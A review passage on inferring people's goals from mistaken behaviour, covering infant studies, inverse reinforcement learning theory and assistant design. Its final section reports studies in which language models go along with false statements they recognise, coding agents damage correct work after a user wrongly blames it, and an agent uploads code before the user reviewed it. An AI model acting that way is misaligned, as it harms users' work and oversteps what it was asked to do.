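Take the man with the loop and use some invented numbers. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that he wants to hang the loop on the prong, and an 80% chance that he just wants to drop it on the table. If he is aiming for the prong and misses, the loop lands close to it 80% of the time. If he is only dropping it, it lands that close 20% of the time. After three near misses, the probability that he wants it on the prong is

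$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^3}{0.2 \times 0.8^3 + 0.8 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.94$$

It would be only 50% after one near miss and 80% after two. This may be why three misses in different directions make such a convincing display, since they scatter around the target and the observer only has to find the middle.

Bad plans leave no such pattern, because the agent that wastes its last key can end up nowhere near its gem. To infer its goal, an observer has to notice what the agent didn't consider. Children may therefore be able to see that someone was aiming for a prong years before they can understand someone who didn't think ahead.

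### When the plan is wrong

Infants expect people to act efficiently, which is a first step towards noticing a bad plan. But they stop expecting this of someone who has been inefficient for no reason. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe a control condition in the detour experiments in which the obstacle stood behind the agent, where it blocked nothing, but the agent still took a roundabout path to the target. Infants later looked for about equally long whether the agent went straight to the target or took the detour again.

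Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that the infants couldn't explain the detour and so had no expectation about what the agent would do next. An adult might have thought the agent hadn't noticed the direct route, and still expected it to go for the same target. The infants responded more like the first plan-recognition programs, which ruled out a goal as soon as the agent wasted a step on the way to it.

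By 18 months, children can sometimes help a person who is going about something in the wrong way. In one of Warneken and Tomasello's tasks, a spoon fell through a small hole in a box. A man tried to get it out through the hole and didn't seem to know about a flap in the side of the box. Infants opened the flap for him. They recognised his goal even though his method couldn't work. But the spoon was the obvious target of his reaching, so they didn't need to understand his mistake to know what he wanted.

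Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) tested whether 18-month-olds can anticipate a mistake. A woman wanted her toy and wrongly believed it was in a particular one of two places. Both places now contained something she would want to avoid. The infants warned her mainly about the place where she thought her toy was. If she didn't know which place it was in, they warned her equally about both.

The second condition matters because infants could produce many such results by following a simpler rule, that people who don't know where something is will get it wrong. But infants couldn't use this rule to predict which wrong place a person will choose, and their warnings depended on the woman's particular belief. Knudsen and Liszkowski also cite evidence from looking times that 18-month-olds distinguish a false belief from ignorance. Still, other laboratories have often failed to reproduce results on false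 beliefs in infants, so these findings are less secure than those on failed reaches. The woman's mistake also came from missing an event, not from planning badly with what she knew.

Three-year-olds can correct someone's poor choice of means. Martin and Olson (2013) had an adult ask children for a particular object she needed, such as a cup for pouring water. If the cup was damaged, the children often ignored the request and gave her an undamaged one. To do this, they had to distinguish what she asked for from why she wanted it. This is the clearest early sign that children can recognize the goal behind a faulty plan, but here too the goal was easy to see and the fault was a visible defect in one object.

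Failing to think ahead is harder for children to understand, because the fault lies in the order of events. McColgan and McCormack (2008) used a toy zoo to test whether children could plan for a doll that would walk past the cages in a fixed order. The children had to leave a camera somewhere that the doll would reach before the animal it wanted to photograph. Five-year-olds could do this, but younger children couldn't. Four-year-olds had trouble even when the researchers shortened the route and gave hints.

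A child who can't work out where the camera should go in the zoo task will probably not see that someone else has left it in the wrong place. If so, children would understand the woman who sets off without her keys at about five, the age at which children in Pillow and Lovett's study could say that a doll had forgotten something. But the zoo task tests children's own planning, and forgetting something is different from never having thought of it. A more direct test would show children two people who arrive at a locked door without a key. One meant to take the key but left it behind, and the other never considered that the door might be locked. The experimenter would then ask what each person had wanted and where each had gone wrong.

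## Can behaviour alone reveal a goal when the errors are unknown?

The observer models described so far start with assumptions about how agents go wrong, such as searching too briefly or forgetting what they have seen. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They proved that even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could be unable to rule out any goal.

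### Three explanations of one choice

In the proof, a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain an agent's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose the woman can turn left outside her door to reach the bus stop or right to reach the café, and she always turns left. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Resulting choice |
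|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Turns left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

She may want the bus and plan well, dislike the bus and have a planner that always picks what she likes least, or have no preference and turn left anyway. If her planner ignores rewards, her behaviour fits any reward function, including one that makes the café worth 100 times as much as the bus.

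This matters if the observer has to choose for her. Suppose each reward lies between −1 and 1. If the observer sends her to the bus stop and she wanted the café, she could lose up to 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) implying that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the maximum.

Observers face a milder ambiguity even when they know how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observers can identify the rewards exactly if they know one policy that has an expected reward of zero in every state. But this doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because reversing the sign of every reward leaves that policy's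 expected reward at zero.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, people often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the rewards.

Any such program also contains the agent's policy, because running the planner on the rewards produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. But once a program contains the policy, each explanation in the table takes only a few more lines. For the first, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest reward. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $(p', R')$ is any of the three pairs in the table, then

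$$K(p', R') \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour, where $c$ covers the extra lines.

The explanation that people would accept is probably much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such differences. The claim that this explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

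Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds only two minus signs to the program, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If the observer found the right explanation, that the woman wants to catch the bus and tends to forget her keys, there would be an almost equally simple one in which she wants to miss the bus and plans backwards.

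The proof assumes that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol only if they already knew that explanation. The proof also allows any planner, however strange. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* extends the argument to complexity measures that count running time as well as length, although for two of the three pairs the planner must be able to read the program that computes the rewards.

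The proof assumes that the observer has only behaviour to go on. The same appendices describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She may want to win money and call because the cards make it likely that her hand is better than her opponent Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and call because his confidence suggests that his hand is better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though she makes the same call. An observer who could examine that reasoning might learn what she wants, but would first have to work out what each part of it refers to.

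### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer who assumes that agents usually plan well can rule out a planner that always picks the worst option. But an observer who applies this assumption too strongly will find no mistakes. If the woman walks to the corner and comes back for her keys, this observer will conclude that she wanted to walk to the corner and back, because that explanation involves the least error.

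Watching the agent do many tasks also helps if it plans the same way each time, because a single planner must then fit all of its behaviour. But a backwards planner can still fit that behaviour if the observer reverses the rewards in every task. Examples with known goals rule this out. If the observer knows that the woman wants a particular bus and sees her run for it, her planner can't be backwards, at least for tasks of that kind. Reddy and colleagues used such examples to learn an agent's beliefs before inferring its rewards.

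The observer can also make substantive assumptions about what counts as an error, for example that people don't forget their passwords on purpose. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and argue that an observer can't learn them from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

One recent result needs no assumption about the form of the errors, only a limit on how much they cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect agents with the same goal. The observer keeps a reward function $R$ only if, for every agent $k$,

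$$V^*(R) - V_k(R) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most reward anyone could earn, $V_k(R)$ is what agent $k$ earns, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest shortfall the observer allows for that agent.

Suppose an observer knows that two people share a goal, which is to reach a bus stop, a café or a park, and that each person gets there at least half the time. One goes to the bus stop on half the days and the café on the rest, so the goal can't be the park. The other splits the days between the bus stop and the park, so it can't be the café. Both must want to reach the bus stop, even though each misses it half the time.

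Kim and colleagues prove that this can work in general if the agents' behaviour is varied enough and the limits are accurate. They also construct cases in which a method based on Boltzmann noise keeps making a large error while their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. But the observer needs to know the limits in advance. If the two people might fail every day, the observer can rule out nothing from their behaviour. The method also never rules out a reward that is the same for every action, so the observer needs another reason to reject it.

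### Learning the errors from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn such biases from data.

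They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with Boltzmann noise. The observer modelled the agent's planner with a neural network and had 8,000 examples of behaviour.

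One method first learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers compared both methods with networks built on the assumption that the agent was optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and with a network that learned everything from scratch.

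To score each method, they planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the route earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's actions in new grids.

| Method | True reward, all agents | True reward, optimal agents | Actions predicted, optimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
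| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns from known rewards first | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Starts near-optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns everything from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that learned from scratch predicted actions best but was almost useless for inferring rewards, scoring 2.6% for every kind of agent. This suggests that its planner had learned to predict behaviour without using the rewards, much like the woman who turns left whatever she wants. The result is a practical example of the impossibility argument and a reason not to judge an observer by how well it predicts actions.

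The two methods with extra assumptions did much better, but their neural network only approximated planning. When the agents were optimal, an exact planning program earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 87% to 89% for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, at least until such networks improve. But the exact program earned only about 9% when an otherwise optimal agent acted with Boltzmann noise, so exact planning still needs a suitable model of errors. The researchers also acknowledge that people's biases may differ between tasks, which would weaken both learning methods.

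### Confident conclusions from a wrong model

Most observers assume a model of errors rather than learning one. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecification, describe how this can lead to mistaken inferences. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an observer with no model of forgetting may conclude that the person likes resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. An agent that planned perfectly would do it on the first day or never. They gave one program a model in which Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A program that allowed for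 hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

More data may not reveal that an observer has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. An observer who thinks the person enjoys the work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands the goal but has a slightly wrong model of how the person pursues it could easily do worse. Selecting the model that predicts best would then give the wrong goal.

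### How accurate does the model need to be?

These examples involve large errors in the observer's model of the agent, but in the worst case small errors can also be harmful. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the inferred reward can be very far from the true one even when the agent differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state. The proof constructs such an agent by changing its probabilities only at the exact actions the observer happens to see.

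Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the observer's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule out such cases. Their main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better won't make them switch. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

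$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average difference between the agent's behaviour and the model's predictions, and $c$ is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards.

They also tested this with recordings of ten people playing *Lunar Lander*. Like the players in Reddy and colleagues' study, these people tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers shifted the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. The result is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and already knew that the player wanted to land on it.

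Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring the distance between two sets of parameters, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but lead to opposite behaviour. Their measure compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rankings are the same.

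They proved that, on this measure, even a tiny error about how much the agent discounts future rewards, or about what its actions do, removes any guarantee that the distance will be less than 0.5. This applies to both optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 990 for entering a shed and takes away 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. If the agent multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, the two cancel out and the shed doesn't affect its behaviour. An observer who assumes this rate can't tell whether the agent's rewards include the shed. But if the agent's true rate is 0.98, the visit is worth 990 minus 980, or 10. If catching the bus is worth 1, an observer who has wrongly included the shed and then uses the true rate will think the agent would rather visit the shed than catch the bus.

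Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derived a limit on how much harm a small error in the discount rate can do. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of rewards fits the data best, which rules out payments that cancel out, like those for the shed. Skalse and Abate object in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that this assumption fails in most real cases.

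This matters less when the observer considers only a short list of goals, such as three gems, because the observer can't invent another goal to explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. Their theorems are therefore a bigger problem for an observer trying to learn everything a person values than for one trying to learn which gem an agent wants.

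Some mistakes about an agent's errors do little harm. Skalse and Abate report that an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise can get β completely wrong and still rank policies correctly. Their theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action, in which case a wrong β only scales all the rewards up or down. It does not cover an observer who has seen just a few actions, so it need not conflict with the earlier finding that overestimating β is especially harmful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a closely related noise model, also treats a wrong noise level as a change of scale. It gives a limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the error, so reducing the error from 20% to 10% cuts the limit to a quarter.

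### When mistakes reveal more

An observer with the right model of an agent's errors may learn more from its mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain this using mutual information, the amount by which seeing an agent's policy reduces uncertainty about its rewards:

$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the rewards $\theta$ before seeing the agent's behaviour $\pi$, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent would behave the same way whatever its rewards, its behaviour reveals nothing about them.

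In an example based on one of their grid puzzles, a woman has time for either a doughnut from a nearby stall or a meal at a café further on. The observer knows that the meal is worth 4 to her and thinks that the doughnut is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If she plans well, she goes to the café in both cases, so the observer learns nothing. If she looks no further than the stall, she stops there when the doughnut is worth 1 and walks on when it is worth 0. An observer who knows how short-sighted she is can therefore tell what the doughnut is worth to her, and so gains one bit of information.

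The advantage depends on what the observer wants to know. The doughnut might, for example, also be worth 5. A good planner would then stop only if it were worth 5, while a short-sighted one would stop if it were worth 1 or 5. If all three values are equally likely, the observer learns the same amount on average from either planner.

An observer who assumes the wrong kind of error can be misled by the same mistake. Suppose the doughnut is really worth 1, and the woman stops because she is short-sighted. The table shows how probable each value is to an observer who knows she is short-sighted and to one who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1.

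| Observer | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she chooses | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Knows she is short-sighted | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 2% | 6% | 92% |

The Boltzmann observer would have done better to ignore her behaviour, since it initially gave the true value a probability of 33%. Chan and colleagues similarly found in simulations that treating agents with systematic biases as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than making no inference at all.

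Their simulations also confirmed that an error can help inference when the observer models it correctly. In small random environments with 64 possible sets of rewards, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, and the researchers used the best strength of each kind in their main statistical comparison.

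They then simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they gave speed enough weight, and the observer gained 0.70 and 0.56 units respectively.

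Observers rarely know exactly how a person errs, but they may not need to. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of error but misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Observers did better even when they mistook one form of short-sightedness for another (a steep discount on future rewards and a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent looks) than when they assumed that the agent wasn't short-sighted.

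## What should an assistant do when it thinks the user has erred?

An assistant that watches someone make a mistake has to detect that something has probably gone wrong, work out what the person was trying to do, and choose whether to stay silent, ask, warn or correct. A program can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. A spelling checker can detect that "paer" isn't a word without identifying whether the writer meant "pear" or "pare". A navigation app can infer that a woman is going to the bus stop but fail to detect that she has left her keys at home.

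### When to ask and when to correct

The following payoffs are invented. Correcting a real error gains 10 points, and a needless correction costs 4. Asking costs 1, because it interrupts the user, but then always leads to the right action. Doing nothing scores 0. If $p$ is the probability that the user has made an error, the expected scores are

$$\text{ask} = 10p - 1, \qquad \text{correct} = 10p - 4(1-p) = 14p - 4$$

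| Probability of an error | Do nothing | Ask | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −3.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The assistant should do nothing if the probability that the user has erred is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 75%, and correct the error if it is above 75%. If the assistant cannot ask, it should start correcting at 29%.

The upper threshold depends on how much harm a needless correction does. Asking and correcting both fix a real error, so correcting is better only when its expected penalty, $4(1-p)$, is less than the one-point penalty for asking. If a needless correction lost 40 points, perhaps because it deleted the only copy of a file, the assistant should keep asking until it was 97.5% sure the user had erred.

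How well the assistant knows the goal also matters. Suppose it is 90% sure that "paer" is a mistake, but thinks "pear" and "pare" are equally likely. If it picks one, it has a 45% chance of being right. If a wrong replacement loses 4 points as well, correcting scores 2.3 and asking scores 8.

Asking is less useful when users can't recognise their own errors. Someone who has slipped knows what they meant to do, but someone with a bad plan may say that everything is fine. Suppose users recognise half of their errors when asked, and the assistant leaves the rest uncorrected. Asking then scores $5p - 1$ and is the best choice only when $p$ is between 20% and 33%. If users recognise fewer than 35% of their errors, asking is never the best choice.

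A warning can work better than a question in these cases because it adds information. A shallow planner who hears "You'll need another key for the second door" learns what she has overlooked, which she wouldn't learn from "Are you sure?" *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) makes the related argument that a user's response to a suggestion depends on what the user can reliably evaluate at that moment, so the assistant should infer this too and plan around it. Otherwise it may treat a yes as agreement when the user couldn't judge the suggestion.

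### Reminders and directions

Zhu and colleagues built an assistant for the forgetful agent in their T-shaped maze. At each step, the assistant can do nothing, remind the user which object to look for, or suggest a move. It receives a small penalty for a reminder, a larger one for a suggestion, and a reward when the user reaches the correct arm. The assistant knows which arm is correct, but has to infer from the user's movements how quickly the user forgets. It learned when to help through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards.

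The assistant rarely intervened for simulated users whose chance of forgetting a sighting was 0.3 or less per step. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and directions. From 0.9 upwards, it relied more on directions, because these users would probably forget a reminder straight away. In sample runs, it gave moderately forgetful users occasional reminders just before they had to choose an arm, but gave a user with no memory only a direction at the last step.

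Whether a reminder or a direction is better depends on how often the user forgets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the correct arm earns 10 points, giving a reminder subtracts 1 and giving a direction subtracts 4. A user who has forgotten the object will guess correctly half the time. A direction just before the turn makes success certain, for an average net gain of 1 point. A reminder helps only if the user remembers it for one step. With a forgetting rate of 0.4, this happens 60% of the time, for an average net gain of 2 points. With a rate of 0.9, it happens 10% of the time, for an average net loss of 0.5 points.

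The experiment shows how an estimate of someone's limits can guide the kind of help they get. However, the users were all simulated, they forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed, and their goal was never in doubt. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether this assistant was more successful than one that treats every user alike, so it isn't clear how much the estimates of forgetfulness helped.

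### Correcting the action or the belief

Under shared control, a person and a program operate a machine together, and the program can adjust the person's steering or joystick movements before they take effect. Reddy and colleagues' *Lunar Lander* program, for example, replaced each player's commands with ones that would have the effect the player expected, but left the player to choose where to land.

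In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that steering someone's actions can prevent an immediate error without correcting the misconception behind it. They give the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. An assistant could tell the cook to boil the egg in a pot instead, but the cook might later microwave another sealed container. Explaining that pressure builds up inside the shell would prevent both accidents.

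Their system, SENSEI, compares a student's plan with an expert's. It divides the expert's knowledge of a task into pieces, such as what type of thing each object is or what an action requires. One neural network predicts which pieces the student has wrong, and another reconstructs the student's version of them. The knowledge gaps are

$$\mathcal{G} = \{(\phi_i, v_i^S) : v_i^S \neq v_i^E\}$$

where $\phi_i$ is a piece of knowledge, $v_i^S$ is the student's version and $v_i^E$ is the expert's. If a student has confused sugar with salt, for example, the assistant explains which is which and leaves the rest of the recipe alone.

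SENSEI was trained on simulated students with one misconception each, but it could also separate several overlapping ones. In a study with 20 people, its guidance corrected 90% of their misconceptions. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people acted on the advice.

But SENSEI assumes that people plan rationally given what they know. It has no separate explanation for slips, so if a cook who knows sugar from salt picks up the wrong jar, it may try to teach the cook the difference. It also treats the expert's knowledge as the standard, which works for microwaves but less well when the user and the expert want different things.

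### Incomplete instructions

Instructions give an assistant further evidence about a user's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) to follow ambiguous instructions by also considering the user's actions. CLIPS assumes that the user works out a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and mentions a few of the important steps. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely her movements would be and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to describe the plan in the words she used. It then combines the two likelihoods using Bayes' rule.

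CLIPS doesn't use its own actions as evidence of what the user wants. If it did, it might infer from its own inaction that the user's goal required no help.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In simplified form,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{movements, words})\; C_g(s,a)$$

where $C_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ if the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$. In one puzzle, a user asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both the blue and green gems, so CLIPS unlocks that one. It can help without first settling which gem the user wants.

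The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 simulated household tasks, such as setting a table. They compared it with versions that used only the user's words or only the user's movements.

| Evidence used | Probability of the true goal, gems | Probability of the true goal, household | Plan length relative to CLIPS, gems | Plan length relative to CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
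| Words and movements (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

In the gem puzzles, 100 people saw the same movements and instructions. On average, they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, slightly less than CLIPS did. CLIPS's choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs.

One puzzle comes close to testing a mistaken request. The user asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while an assistant that follows the instruction literally fetches one. This request is only incomplete, and the researchers didn't test wrong instructions. Those would probably mislead CLIPS, because it assumes that an instruction describes part of a good plan. If a user asked for a blue key when she needed a red one, CLIPS would treat this as evidence that she wanted something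 behind a blue door.

CLIPS can't ask her which key she meant, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that later versions could ask clarifying questions, choosing them by how much the answers would reveal about the goal.

### Mistaken requests to language models

Language-model assistants can ask questions and give warnings, but they often do neither. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements. Each statement appeared once alone and once in a routine request that described a task, specified the output and discouraged unsolicited comments. The last column of the table shows how often a model that had corrected a statement in isolation went along with it in a request.

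| Model | Corrected in isolation | Corrected in a request | Went along with a known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% | 81% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% | 19% |

These models could detect the errors but didn't mention them. Measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B support this. How improbable the model found the false words had a correlation of 0.96 between the two conditions. When the researchers shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with making corrections, its correction rate in their tests rose from 0% to 58%.

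The rates in the table are probably higher than everyday use would produce. The researchers prepared up to ten versions of each request, and a model typically went along with the error after one to four attempts. The instruction not to comment also gave the models a reason not to mention the error. Still, someone who asks for no comments probably doesn't know the request contains a mistake, and might well want to be told.

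Users of coding agents, assistants that write and run software, are often wrong about what caused a fault in a program. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), people who report a fault often include their own theory of its cause, and a wrong theory frequently misleads the assistant. Some of the benchmark's tasks include a plausible but incorrect theory to test whether an assistant will set it aside when its own checks contradict it.

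*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone wrongly blames an assistant's finished work for a later fault. In each of its 365 tasks, the work is correct and the assistant can access evidence supporting it, but the facts that would settle the matter are in a system it can't reach. The assistant should therefore leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

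In one task, a manager blames a security certificate setting for a website fault and asks the assistant to fix the problem. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would cut off the site's secure connections. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this and removed the setting anyway. The model can't have been simply obeying an order, because the manager didn't say what to change.

The researchers tested 14 models, which damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of these it had already cited evidence that the work was correct. As in Chen and colleagues' study, recognising an error didn't guarantee a sensible response to it.

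In tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, simple safeguards made the models less likely to damage correct work, which they did in 42% of runs without any safeguard. Requiring them to present new evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13%. Blocking irreversible actions until the model cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request again reduced it to 12%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an assistant needs to be much surer before making a correction that could do serious harm.

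Every statement in Chen and colleagues' benchmark was false, and so was every accusation in Mao and colleagues'. A model that disputed everything would do well on both but would be a poor assistant. Mao and colleagues say their design could also include justified complaints. Without them, the results measure how often models accept a user's error but not how often they would wrongly reject a correct request.

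Other studies describe assistants that override or go beyond what users wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, distinguishes misreading a developer's intention from overreach, in which the assistant does something the developer didn't request. In an example from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a user asked for a few small code changes. The assistant made them and uploaded the result before the user had reviewed it, and the user had to undo the upload.

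The study of 20,574 sessions counts an action as a misreading or overreach only if the developer visibly objects, so it misses cases that nobody noticed or mentioned. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who don't volunteer corrections, so the assistants can't treat silence as approval.

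### Choices that look like mistakes

An assistant may also mistake a considered choice for an error. A woman who takes the long way to the bus stop may have overlooked the short cut, or she may like the view. If she stops for a doughnut on the way to a café, she may have given in to temptation or changed her mind. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right.

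*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that acts on the preferences it infers from a person's orders. It proves that the second robot can do better when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. But that robot can do worse if its model leaves out something the person cares about. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes disobey, but err on the side of obedience.

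The following example uses invented numbers. A woman tells her navigation app where to go each morning. She wants the bus stop on 90% of mornings and the café on the rest. When she wants the bus stop, she says "café" by mistake 2% of the time, and she never makes the opposite mistake. If she says "café", the probability that she has misspoken is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1} \approx 0.15$$

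With the payoffs from the start of this section, the app should ask. But if its model leaves out the possibility that she wants to go anywhere except the bus stop, the app will be less accurate and also more confident. It will be certain that she has misspoken and will send her to the bus stop without asking.

People may also object to an assistant that overrules them even when it is right, because they value making their own decisions. Suppose that correcting someone without asking costs a further $k$ points, whether or not the correction is right. The advantage of correcting over asking is then

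$$1 - k - 4(1-p)$$

If $k$ is more than 1, this is negative however sure the assistant is. So if being overruled bothers people more than answering a question does, the assistant should always ask when there is time and the user can answer. A driver about to hit a parked car can't stop to answer a question, so with $k$ at 2, the assistant should intervene once the probability of an error is above 43%.

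OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The new version also describes how models should use past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

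*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new guidance that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people who are making a mistake, then let them make it.

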